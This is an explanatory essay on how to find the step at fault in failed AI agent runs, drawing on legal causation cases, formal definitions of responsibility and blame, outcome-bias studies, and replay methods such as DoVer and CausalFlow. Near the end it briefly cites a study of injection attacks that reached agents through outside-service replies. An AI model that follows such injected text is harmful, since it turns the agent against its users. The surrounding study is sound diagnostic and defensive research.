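When two people commit wrongs in succession, the legal rule on intervening acts relieves the first of liability if the second person's act breaks the chain of causation. According to Hart and Honoré, the acts that break the chain are mainly free and deliberate ones.

Courts also held the later wrongdoer responsible under the doctrine of last clear chance. At common law, people whose own negligence contributed to an accident traditionally recovered nothing. In the English case *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man tied his donkey's forefeet and left it on a road, where a wagon going too fast ran it over. He recovered damages despite his carelessness because the driver could still have avoided the donkey. The doctrine made that all-or-nothing rule less harsh, and courts have needed it less since legislation allowed them to divide the damages.

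In *March v Stramare* (1991), the High Court of Australia considered an accident that involved an earlier careless act and a later one. At about 1 a.m., an employee of a fruit and vegetable business parked a truck along the centre line of a six-lane road in Adelaide to unload it, with its hazard and parking lights on. March, who was drunk, drove into the back of it and was hurt. The trial judge assigned 30% of the responsibility to the employee and the business, and 70% to March. The state's appeal court held that March's negligence was the cause of his injuries.

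The High Court restored the trial judge's decision. The employee owed a duty of care to all road users, including drunk ones, and March's later fault didn't cancel the employee's. Under a last-clear-chance test, March would have borne the whole loss because he was the last person who could have prevented the crash.

Suppose one agent drafts invoices and another reviews them. If the second agent skips a review, the first agent's errors still contributed to the failure, much as the parked truck did. A draft with errors is dangerous because the review might not happen, so the developer has reason to repair both agents. When one agent makes every mistake, as in the original run, no other agent shares the liability, but the developer still has to choose which steps to repair.

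Four of the five judges in *March* thought the but-for test shouldn't be the only test of causation, and also relied on common sense and policy. Justice McHugh agreed with the result but thought the but-for test alone should decide causation, and that any further limits on liability were matters of policy. On his view, a rule requiring annotators to name the earliest mistake would also be a policy. It might be a good one, but the structural model can't establish that an earlier cause is more of a cause than a later one.

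### The instruction to name the earliest step

Studies of failed agent runs often adopt such a rule but differ on which mistakes qualify. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) define the root cause as "the first divergence from a correct execution", but when they describe the labels for their own collection of 50 failed runs, they call the target the "first consequential error". A misspelled search that the agent immediately corrects is a divergence but has no consequence for the invoice.

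*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) follows Who&When and defines the target as the earliest decisive error. A language model first finds mistakes and checks whether the agent later repaired each one. The method keeps the mistakes that affected the end of the run or took more than half the run to repair, and the language model then picks the critical step.

For comparison, they also ask language models to find the critical step directly. The prompt defines this step as "the EARLIEST error instance that remains ACTIVE (unrepaired) at the terminal step", which would be the wrong address in the original invoice run.

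The prompt for their own method is less clear about the invoice. If a later step only repeats, passes on or amplifies an earlier mistake, the model must "select the earlier step where the mistake originated". But skipping the review was a separate mistake, so this instruction doesn't rule it out. The prompt also says the run could have succeeded without the critical error. If nothing else changes, that is true of the skipped review but not of the wrong address.

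The instructions use recoverability "only as a tie-breaker", in favor of the earliest step that made recovery unlikely or impossible. The agent could still have recovered after the wrong address, so the tie-breaker would select the skipped review. Two models could follow these instructions sensibly and choose different steps.

One example from Qi and colleagues shows how their approach differs from choosing the first mistake. A customer wants to change an airline booking and perhaps upgrade it for at most $200. At step 9, the agent ignores the customer's preferred flight times, but this does no lasting harm. At step 13, it leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25, it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline requires the same cabin class on both flights. The agent then repeatedly fails to make the payment and transfers the customer to a human.

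Their method chooses step 25, as the human annotators did. Qi and colleagues explain that correcting step 13 would still have left the impossible upgrade at step 25. This reasoning is sensible, but it assumes the later mistake still happens, whereas their formal definition assumes the rest of the run would "unfold correctly" after a correction. Under that definition, correcting step 9 would have been enough to save the run, as long as the customer's request was achievable.

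They also tested whether a better choice of step helps the agent when it tries again. A language model wrote hints about the critical step, which was identified either by their method or by a direct prompt. On 100 coding tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 72% to 80% when their method chose the step and to 78% when the direct prompt did. Both kinds of hint targeted the earliest critical step, so the experiment doesn't compare early repairs with late ones.

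### Repairing step 1 or step 3

The practical argument for repairing a mistake early is that this prevents its consequences, including the work of recovering from it. An agent may discover a mistake but have too few steps left to finish the task, which is why Qi and colleagues keep some repaired mistakes as candidates. Timing also matters if a program will intervene during a run, so they count a prediction as useful for that purpose if it falls up to three steps before the labelled step, but not after it, when the intervention may come too late.

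The argument for repairing a late step is that agents recover from many early mistakes. In 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues' annotators found 331 mistakes besides the critical ones. The agents later corrected 62% of them, and another 7% had no effect on later steps. These percentages are rough because annotators often disagreed about the outcome of a mistake. Leaving out the critical mistakes also makes recovery look more common than it is for mistakes in general. Even so, a developer who repaired every early mistake would spend much of her time on ones that did no lasting harm.

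For the invoice agent, running the review at step 3 is a better repair than correcting the address at step 1, both in the original run and over many runs, because a review fixes either error.

But this assumes that a review catches every error. The table shows the failure rates if a review catches each error independently with a lower probability. In the middle column, the agent still runs only half its reviews, and in the last column, it still makes its usual errors.

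| Chance that a review catches an error | Failures if the address is always right | Failures if the review always runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 13.8% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 21.3% |

Always running the review prevents more failures than always getting the address right, but only if the review catches each error with a probability above about 0.59.

One of the two errors may also be easier for a review to catch. A reviewer can catch a wrong total by recalculating it from the order. But if it checks the address against the client record the agent opened at step 1, it will confirm the wrong address, because the agent opened the wrong record. The developer then has to repair step 1 or have the reviewer look up the client again.

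## Is the step that caused the failure the step that deserves the blame?

Suppose the agent opens the right client record at step 1 and copies the address exactly, but the client moved last month and nobody updated the record. The total is right, but the invoice goes to the old address. A review wouldn't change this, because it would compare the invoice with the same record and find nothing wrong.

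Copying the address was a but-for cause of this failure, because the agent could have asked the client to confirm the address and would then have got it right. The step's degree of responsibility is 1. In the original run, where the agent opened the wrong client's record, the wrong address had a degree of only 1/2, because the total was wrong too. The measure assigns more responsibility to a step the agent carried out correctly than to one it got wrong.

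### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what the agent knew before it acted. We list the situations the agent considered possible, work out how responsible its action would be for the outcome in each one, and take the average:

degree of blame = the sum, over all situations, of P(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

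The situations can differ in the facts or in how the world works. For example, the agent may not know whether a record is out of date or which errors a review can catch. The action's responsibility is 0 in any situation where the failure doesn't happen.

Suppose 5% of the company's records are out of date, the agent knows this, and nothing else can go wrong. Copying the address has a responsibility of 1 for the failure if the record is out of date, and 0 if the record is right, because then there is no failure. The degree of blame for copying the address is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05.

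At step 3, the original agent has a draft that it hasn't checked, and 40% of its drafts contain an error. Skipping the review has a responsibility of 1 if the draft contains one or two errors and 0 if it contains none, so its degree of blame is 0.4. In the runs that failed, skipping the review and copying the old address each had a responsibility of 1, but skipping the review carries eight times as much blame.

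The result of a run doesn't affect these figures. When this agent skips the review, the invoice is still correct 60% of the time, and the agent deserves as much blame in those runs as in the ones where the invoice is wrong. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which one it is. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

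### Whose knowledge counts?

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that the probabilities describe the agent's knowledge, not how often things happen. An agent that believed records were never out of date would therefore have no blame for copying an outdated one. Similarly, a marksman who has the live bullets but is certain he has blanks has a responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0.

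Judging blame by what a person believed could excuse carelessness. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a driver who has had several beers and believes he is unlikely to cause an accident. In such cases they would use the probabilities the person should have had, much as a court might ask what a doctor should have known about a drug.

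This standard suits AI agents, because a log shows what text was available to the agent but not what probabilities the agent assigned. Suppose the client record shows that someone last confirmed the address in 2019, and 30% of addresses that old are wrong. The degree of blame for copying it is then 0.3, even if the agent ignored the date.

We have to apply the standard to every step. Suppose the request in the original run included the client's tax number, so a careful reader would have known that the agent had opened the wrong record. The mistake would still have done no harm if the agent had later run the review. With probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, the agent skips the review and gets the total right, in which case the wrong address has a responsibility of 1. With probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, it skips the review and also gets the total wrong, in which case the responsibility is 1/2.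 The degree of blame for using the wrong record is therefore 0.375 × 1 + 0.125 × 1/2 = 0.4375. But the agent should also have known at step 3 that the address was wrong, so the blame for skipping the review rises from 0.4 to 1.

Chockler and Halpern also consider what someone knows after the outcome. In their example, Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and Glenn catches one. A third of such colds would not have happened without the spray, so Joe's degree of blame is now 1/3. Later knowledge also raises the blame for copying the out-of-date record from 0.05 to 1, because the invoice went to an old address and so the record must have been wrong. Chockler and Halpern say that some legal theories use this later knowledge. But a developer who used it here would get the degree of responsibility again, and could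 no longer distinguish copying the record from skipping the review.

### The cost of doing otherwise

At step 4 the agent still doesn't know whether its unreviewed draft contains an error, so sending the draft has a degree of blame of 0.4, the same as skipping the review. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definition.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include the alternatives. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Tom's death depended on Bob's choice, but people don't usually blame someone for refusing to die. They define the degree of blameworthiness of an action for an outcome, compared with some alternative, as

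δ × (N − c) / N

where δ is how much more likely the action made the outcome than the alternative would have, and c is how much more the alternative would have cost. Each is 0 if the difference goes the other way. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs matter. If there are several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest result.

The table uses invented costs and sets N to 100. In all three rows, δ equals the degree of blame.

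| Step | Alternative | Degree of blame | Extra cost of the alternative | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the address from the record | Ask the client to confirm it | 0.05 | 10 | 0.045 |
| Skipping the review | Run the review | 0.4 | 1 | 0.396 |
| Sending the unreviewed invoice | Hold it back | 0.4 | 90 | 0.04 |

The blame for sending the invoice is now about a tenth of the blame for skipping the review, because not sending it would have left the client without a bill. But this depends on counting the missing bill as a cost, and the definition leaves that choice and the choice of N largely to the person applying it.

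Blameworthiness also depends on which outcome we ask about. Suppose six people are about to die, and pulling a lever would give only the sixth a chance of surviving. Someone who doesn't pull it has some blameworthiness for the sixth person's death but none for the other five. In the invoice example, we can replace outcome F (a wrong invoice goes out) with G (no correct invoice goes out). Holding the invoice back would have made G certain, so sending it has no blameworthiness for G.

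The definition works poorly for groups. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each had good reason to think the others would overfish anyway, his own restraint would probably have changed nothing, so his blameworthiness is low. The same problem can arise in systems of several AI agents. Suppose one agent looks up addresses, another works out totals, nobody reviews the invoices, and each agent knows that the other is wrong 90% of the time. A mistake by either one then raises the chance of a wrong invoice by only 0.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest also judging the group as a single agent, then dividing the blame among its members by degree of responsibility.

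### What the agent was trying to do

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an action to affect an outcome if the agent would have had no reason to prefer that action had the outcome already been settled. In one example, a surgeon removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer, and the patient dies. The operation caused the death. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but he didn't intend the patient to die.

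Under their definition, blameworthiness doesn't depend on what a person intended. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one is fully blameworthy for the one death, although he meant only to save the five. They therefore treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as three components of moral responsibility, and don't expect any one of them to determine it alone.

The formal definition assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that we know how much it values each outcome. Nobody knows these values for a language model, but a developer could try something similar by rerunning the agent under different conditions. If the agent has a step limit, for example, she could remove it. If the agent then runs the review every time, it was probably skipping reviews to save steps. If it still skips them, it may have overlooked the instruction. The original runs look the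 same in both cases, but she would fix the first problem by changing the limit and the second by changing the instruction.

### Judging a decision by its result

Under all these definitions, blame for a step depends on what the agent could have known beforehand, but people also consider the result when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain from a heart condition. His physician decided to perform an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

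Across all the matched cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 higher. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven also gave higher scores to decisions that turned out well.

Each student rated both versions of a case, and many remembered their earlier answers, which probably made the effect smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version.

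| Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Unlike the students, most people in this study said that outcomes should count. Their average answer was above 4 in every group, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people said that outcomes shouldn't count, and they still gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The effect is therefore well supported, but calling it a bias assumes a standard that most of these people didn't accept.

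Using the result to judge a decision can be reasonable when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose a careful agent sends a wrong invoice 5% of the time and a careless one 20%, and a developer thinks she is equally likely to have either. After one failure, the probability that her agent is careless rises from 50% to 80%. But once she reads the log and sees that the agent opened the right record and copied the address exactly, the failure gives her no further evidence about how carefully it handled the address. Baron and Hershey removed this reason for using the result by giving people all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

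In another experiment, 40 people learned what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. A man chose a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice at 15.1 when told the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when told it would have paid $300. A developer who reruns an agent gets the same kind of information. When she sees that asking the client would have saved the invoice, copying the record may look like a worse decision, although the agent couldn't have had that information when it acted.

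Knowing the result also makes it seem more likely to have happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff told people how a story ended and asked what probability others would give that ending without knowing it. Their estimates were higher than those of people who didn't know the ending. If hindsight made a 5% chance that an address was old look like 30%, the degree of blame for copying it would rise from 0.05 to 0.3.

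People do consider what the agent knew, though. Kirfel and Phillips found that an agent's ignorance affects even judgments about who caused an outcome. Reminding people of the agent's reasons may also reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which the bias fell when people considered a decision-maker's intentions before judging the decision. A developer could ask reviewers to rate each step before they see how the run ended. She would have to include some successful runs, because reviewers who see only failures already know the result.

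### Rescuing the run or finding an error

The criteria researchers use to label agents' runs also differ on whether to blame a sound step that had a bad result. CausalFlow tests only whether replacing a step rescues the run. Yeh and colleagues instead look for uncorrected errors that contributed to the failure, and judge each step by the task and what came before it. They dropped the rescue requirement because several errors often combine, and because annotators usually can't obtain a perfect replacement or rerun the agent from the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues' definition requires both an error and a rescue.

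The rescue criterion gives the wrong answer in the case of the out-of-date record. Asking the client would have saved the invoice, so the criterion selects the copying step, although the agent did nothing wrong there. Yeh and colleagues' criterion correctly selects no step. When they built their collection, they removed 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. For example, one search tool timed out whatever the agent searched for. A developer's own logs will include such runs, so she needs to let annotators answer "none of the agent's steps", because otherwise they will sometimes have to name a sound step.

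The error criterion fails when the record shows that someone last confirmed the address in 2019. The agent had a clear warning and could easily have asked the client, but copying an old address isn't one of the kinds of error that Yeh and colleagues count, such as making something up or calling a tool wrongly, so their criterion again selects no step. The rescue criterion does select the copying step, but only because it selects that step in both versions. Neither criterion depends on how likely the failure was, given what the agent could see.

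Yeh and colleagues' method for finding errors learns from successful runs what steps usually look like, then flags unusual steps in failed ones. In 88 failed runs, annotators had labelled an average of 44% of the steps it flagged, compared with 22% of those GPT-5 flagged. But an unusual step need not be a cause, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge, and a harmful step may not be unusual. The original invoice agent skipped the review in 37.5% of its successful runs, so a method that learned from those runs might not flag a skipped review.

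### What a learner gets wrong

Suppose a developer finds the but-for causes of each failure and trains the agent never to repeat them. In the original run, these are skipping the review and sending the invoice. If the agent stops skipping reviews, it will send no more wrong invoices. The same is true if it stops sending invoices, but then the chance that no correct invoice goes out rises from 20% to 100%. Sending was part of every successful run as well as every failed one, which can't be learned from the failures alone.

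An unreviewed draft is correct 60% of the time. If a correct invoice is worth 1 to the company and a wrong one costs it w, sending an unreviewed draft is worth 0.6 − 0.4w on average, while holding it back is worth nothing. Sending is better unless a wrong invoice costs more than 1.5 times what a correct one is worth. Reviewing the draft first is better than either, as long as the review is cheap. The agent therefore needs to learn not to send an invoice without a review, which is a rule about the two steps together.

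A learner that corrects steps only in failed runs also misses most of the cases where this agent carelessly skips the review, because 60% of those runs succeed.

If the developer also forbids the agent to copy addresses from the record, the agent will have to ask every client to confirm their address. With 5% of records out of date, it would ask 20 clients for each failure it prevented. That makes sense only if a misdirected invoice is more than 20 times as bad as asking a client. Otherwise the agent should keep copying addresses, and the company should update its records.

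## How can a counterfactual test be run on an agent's log?

In the invoice model, we could set a variable and work out the result from the equations. A developer has no equations for her agent, but she often still has the agent and can run it again. The procedure, called replay, has five parts:

1. Restore the agent's situation just before the step to be tested.
2. Change the step, or let the agent choose it again.
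3. Let the agent carry on to the end.
4. Score the outcome.
5. Repeat, because the agent may choose differently each time.

### Restoring the situation

A language model chooses its next action from the text it receives, so the developer needs the exact instructions, tool descriptions and messages from that point in the run. She also has to restore whatever the agent's tools can read or change, such as files, a database or a browser. A log of messages doesn't contain all of this. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *DoVer* that they couldn't replay runs from the published Who&When logs, so they had to run the tasks again and save a checkpoint at each step. Actions in the real world are harder still to handle, because some, such as sending an invoice, can't be undone. Shah uses simulated tools in his demonstrations and leaves tools with real side effects out of scope.

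Without a checkpoint, a developer can start from the beginning and repeat the recorded actions. But the same actions may lead to a different state. For example, if someone has changed the client's address in the database since the original run, looking up the client will return the new address.

A checkpoint can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. They took snapshots in 24 situations and compared how the original run and restored copies continued. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. The snapshots were identical byte for byte, and five copies of the same snapshot always continued the same way. Yet the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when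 tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

The environment used the next number in a random stream to determine whether a tool failed, and the snapshots didn't record the position in that stream. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 situations at both failure rates.

A missing detail like this could easily mislead the developer of the invoice agent. Suppose the agent calls the review tool, the tool fails, and the agent sends the wrong invoice anyway. The developer restores the state before step 1, rewords the instructions and runs the agent again. This time the tool happens to work and the review corrects the invoice, so she concludes that her new wording fixed the problem.

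One way to check the restored state is to continue from it without changing anything and compare the result with the original run. Comparing several restored copies with one another wouldn't reveal an error in that state, since they would all start with the same error. It helps to compare every action with the original run, not just the outcome. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the final grade was the same every time because the script retried each failed tool until it worked.

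### The same random draws or new ones

Even with a perfect restoration, the developer has to decide whether to reuse the recorded random numbers or draw new ones. Suppose the invoice agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and runs the review if it is below 0.5. In the recorded run the agent skipped the review, so the number was at least 0.5. If the developer corrects the total and keeps this number, the agent skips the review again, and the invoice still goes out with the wrong address. If the developer draws a new number, the agent runs the review half the time.

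Keeping the original random draws tests what would have happened in this run, while new draws show what tends to happen from that point on. Someone deciding whether the wrong address made a difference to this client's invoice needs the original draws, and someone choosing a repair for future runs needs new ones.

To answer the first question, Judea Pearl's method infers the hidden factors, such as the random number above, from what happened. We then make the change and work out the result with the hidden factors kept the same. This requires a model of how the hidden factors determine each choice, and the probabilities from a language model don't supply one.

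To see why, suppose the agent skips the review with probability 0.51 after a wrong address and 0.49 after a right one. A program could turn a random number into a choice in at least two ways:

- It lists the options alphabetically, so "review" comes before "skip". After the wrong address, "review" covers the numbers up to 0.49, so the recorded number was above that. After the right address, "review" covers the numbers up to 0.51. The agent would therefore still have skipped the review, unless the number was between 0.49 and 0.51, which has a probability of about 4%.
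- It lists the likelier option first. After the wrong address, "skip" covers the numbers up to 0.51, so the recorded number was below that. After the right address, "review" comes first and covers the same range, so the agent would certainly have run the review.

Because the total was also wrong, correcting the address would almost certainly not have saved the invoice with the first program, but certainly would have with the second. Both programs produce the same probabilities, so no number of reruns with new draws could distinguish them. Triantafyllou and colleagues raised the same difficulty about structural models in general. A developer could choose the program her agent runs on, but the verdict would then depend on the order of a list, which seems irrelevant to who or what was at fault.

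A developer may not be able to reuse the original random draws. Shah explains that the output of a model hosted by a provider can vary even on settings meant to remove randomness, because rounding errors depend on which other requests the computer processes at the same time. When he ran a model alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed, it replayed exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four repeated calls they could compare gave the same text, while all 34 calls did on a system they controlled. The hosted sample is very small, but a developer who relies on exact replay should test it on her own setup.

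Sharing draws between two reruns also reduces noise. Suppose we run the agent ten times with the total corrected and ten times with the total left wrong. While the address is wrong, the chance of success is 0.5 either way. With separate draws, the two success rates would typically differ by about 0.2 through luck alone. If each pair of runs shared the draw that decides the review, both runs in the pair would always have the same result.

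### Redrawing a step

Shah's replay program, Causal Agent Replay, uses new draws throughout. It lets a developer force a particular action, replace what the agent observed, edit the earlier messages, or switch to another model from some step on. To find the step at fault, it uses a simpler method in which the same agent chooses the step again, without any correction, and then carries on. The program repeats this many times and compares the failure rate with the recorded run, which failed.

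For the invoice agent we can calculate the results from its habits:

| Redrawn step | Failure rate afterwards | Fall in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1: address | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2: total | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3: review | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4: sending | 1 | 0 |

The largest fall is at step 1, but that doesn't show that the address mattered most, because redrawing step 1 gives the agent another attempt at the whole job. Likewise, step 2 scores 0.5 only because the agent gets another chance to run the review at step 3. A new total alone can't fix this invoice, since the address is already wrong.

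Shah noticed this problem and proposed the point-of-commitment rule, which is to pick the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last point at which choosing again could prevent the failure. For the invoice, it is step 3, the skipped review. The rule also works well on Shah's refund example, where issuing the refund follows automatically from the decision to refund. Redrawing the refund call changes nothing, so the program selects the decision.

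We could also deal with the problem by using the rise in the failure rate from each row of the table to the next. These rises equal the falls in the chance of avoiding failure given in the first section. Unlike the rule, this method still gives the address some credit.

The rule has a weakness when a late step has a small chance of preventing the failure. Suppose the agent holds back one invoice in ten. Redrawing step 4 then lowers the failure rate by 0.1, so the rule should select the sending instead of the skipped review. Whether it does depends on how many times we rerun the agent. A standard 95% bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, excludes zero here once at least four reruns avoid the failure. That happens 13% of the time with 20 reruns and 99% with 100. More reruns therefore make the rule more likely to select the sending, which is arguably the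 worse answer.

Scoring errors can also make a step seem to have an effect when it has none. If a language model scores the outcomes and mistakes one failed run in ten for a success, redrawing step 4 will seem to have an effect even when the agent always sends the invoice. Shah recommends scoring by fixed rules where possible. The result also depends on which failure the rules describe. If we score whether a correct invoice went out, holding the invoice back still counts as a failure, and the rule for finding the step at fault selects step 3 again.

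Shah tested the program on small artificial models in which he knew the answer. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the rule identified it. In another, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong. The program also estimates each step's Shapley value. In this second model, its estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered, whose exact values are both 0.455, and about 0 for the third.

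The second test also exposes a weakness in the latest-step rule, which selects the second step even though both steps contributed equally and differ only in their order. The exact total of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing the first step lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.09, since both steps must go wrong again, while redrawing the second lowers it to 0.3. Shah includes the Shapley estimate for such cases. He reports no test on real agents' runs with known causes, so his results show only that the calculations work when the model is simple and the restoration is perfect.

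### Replacing a step with a correct one

Most other replay methods correct the step instead of redrawing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *AgenTracer* to label failed runs automatically. A language model reads the whole run, any error messages and the right answer to the task. It then proposes a small correction to each step in turn, starting from the first, and the agents continue from there. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled the decisive error.

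The method makes one correction and one rerun per step, so, like Xia and colleagues' definition, it can pick a harmless early step just because the rerun gave the agent another attempt at the job.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also made failures on purpose. They corrupted a step in a successful run, had the agents continue, and labelled that step as decisive if the new run failed. This seems safer because they know where they put the fault, but the new run can fail for other reasons. If they made a harmless change before step 1, the invoice agent would still fail 20% of the time for its usual reasons, and they would wrongly label the change as decisive in those runs.

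The two approaches produced more than 2,000 labelled runs, and a small model was trained on them to find decisive errors without any reruns. When failing systems were given its diagnoses over three rounds, their performance rose by between 4.8% and 14.2%. This suggests the diagnoses contain useful advice, but advice can help even if it names the wrong step.

Ma and colleagues start from a suspicion and test it. Their method, DoVer, first divides a run into attempts, each consisting of a plan and the actions that follow from it. A language model names a suspected mistake in each attempt and writes a change to the plan or to an instruction that the coordinating agent gives another agent. DoVer then restores the checkpoint, makes the change and runs the rest three times. Ma and colleagues sort the results into four groups:

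- Validated: at least two of the three runs succeed.
- Partially validated: fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the change and get more than 20% further through the task.
- Refuted: the agents carry out the change in at least two runs but make no such progress.
- Inconclusive: everything else.

The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on the tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on an easier set and 49% on mathematical problems. On the Who&When tasks and the easier set, between 29% and 67% of the suspicions were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the new instruction. In one run, DoVer told an agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one page instead. Ma and colleagues added the missing tool and improved how the agent handled PDF files, and DoVer could then rescue this run and two others.

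Editing an instruction is therefore weaker than an intervention in a structural model. If a developer tells the invoice agent to run the review and the agent skips it again, she still doesn't know whether a review would have helped. So it makes sense to keep "inconclusive" separate from "refuted".

Refuted suspicions also need care because they may still be correct. If a wrong address and another mistake would each have spoiled the invoice, correcting only the address doesn't save the run, so DoVer could refute the suspicion that the address was at fault. The partially validated group may help here if whoever measures progress counts a correct address as a step towards the goal.

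Ma and colleagues found that several different changes could each rescue the same run, and they conclude that looking for one step at fault is often a mistake. This is reasonable for repairs, and the Halpern–Pearl definitions also allow several causes. But some of the rescues may have nothing to do with the change. They compare DoVer with two methods in which a model criticises its own answer at the end, neither of which rescued any of 26 failed runs. It would be more useful to compare DoVer with resuming each run from the same checkpoint without an edit, which would show how often runs succeed anyway.

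### One success in several tries

*CausalFlow* tries three replacements for each step and holds the step responsible if any of them leads to success. Trying several helps because a single replacement may fail because it was a poor suggestion, even if the original step was at fault. But when the agent's later choices vary, more tries also mean more chances to succeed by luck.

The table shows the danger for the invoice agent when we correct one step and let the agent decide the later steps again. The last column shows how much the correction raises the chance of success compared with leaving the step unchanged.

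| Corrected step | Success in one rerun | At least one success in three | At least two in three | Increase due to the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right address | 0.875 | 0.998 | 0.957 | 0.375 |
| 2: right total | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3: review run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4: invoice held back | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Correcting only the total does nothing to fix the invoice, but the invoice still comes out right in at least one of three reruns with probability 0.875. If the run contained 20 harmless steps before the review, this test would flag 17 or 18 of them as responsible. Requiring two successes in three, as DoVer does, lowers the chance of a false verdict to 0.5, which is still high. A developer can avoid the problem by rerunning each promising replacement several times and comparing the results with those from an equal number of reruns where she leaves the step unchanged.

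Estimating a success rate to within about 0.1 takes roughly 100 reruns per step, or 5,000 for a 50-step run. It therefore makes sense to test a few suspected steps with enough reruns instead of testing every step once.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%, across four sets of tasks. For the programming tasks, a computer ran the repaired version to see if it worked. For the other three sets, which covered school mathematics, web searches and medical questions, a language model predicted or judged the result. People checked 30 repairs from each of the two search-based sets and agreed with 91% and 86% of those they could decide on.

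Luck may account for some of the repairs. When the method ran three times on the same 12 failed mathematics runs, it repaired 7, 8 and 6 of them. In another test on 100 mathematics runs, with five replacements per step, 615 of the 825 steps tested had at least two successful replacements. This averages about six steps per run, whereas the main results describe one or two responsible steps in most repaired runs. The test does little to locate a fault if replacing nearly any step can repair the run.

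Another explanation is that the replacements give the answer away. As in AgenTracer, the model that writes them is given the correct answer and instructed not to use it directly. For the invoice, a "corrected" address lookup could include a note with the right total. The run would then succeed, and the address lookup would be blamed for both errors. CausalFlow tested this by withholding the correct answer. The share of successful replacements fell from 63% to 41% on the harder search tasks and from 65% to 59% on the medical ones, but hardly changed in mathematics and rose slightly in programming. So the answer matters most where the agent has to find information. If a replacement supplies information the agent never found, its success shows that the information would have helped, but not that the agent made a mistake at that step.

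### Imagining the rerun

The method that needs the least computation uses a language model to predict the effect of a correction, without rerunning the agent. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to go through Pearl's three stages in words. The model infers from the log why an agent acted as it did, for example because it misunderstood the request. It then writes the action the agent should have taken, writes out the next three to five turns as they might have gone, and predicts whether the task would have succeeded. It selects the earliest step whose correction it predicts would have led to success.

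Answers to this prompt matched the labelled step in Who&When more often than answers to a plain one. The match rate was 47% of runs, up from 17%, for the automatically built systems, and 29%, up from 12%, for the hand-built ones. Asking about consequences seems to help, but a match with a label doesn't show that the imagined continuation was right, and nobody reran the agents to check.

For the invoice agent, a model might predict that correcting the address leads to a correct invoice because it leaves out the wrong total or assumes that a competent agent would run the review. The real agent skips half its reviews, and a single log contains no evidence of this. Three to five turns may also be too few when a mistake affects the result 30 steps later.

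Weng and colleagues warn that an AI system did about 95% of the work on their paper, including the experiments and the writing, and they advise readers to treat the findings with caution.

A developer could still use imagined reruns to choose a few steps to test with real reruns, much as DoVer uses a language model's guesses about which step is at fault.

### A proposed standard for evidence

Pakhomov and Nijkamp think researchers should hold explanations of agents' failures to a stricter standard. To show why reading finished runs isn't enough, they examined a collection of attacks on agents. In 84.9% of the runs where an attack succeeded, the harmful text had reached the agent through a reply from an outside service. That figure mostly reflects the collection's makeup rather than any special danger in such replies, because 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that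 way.

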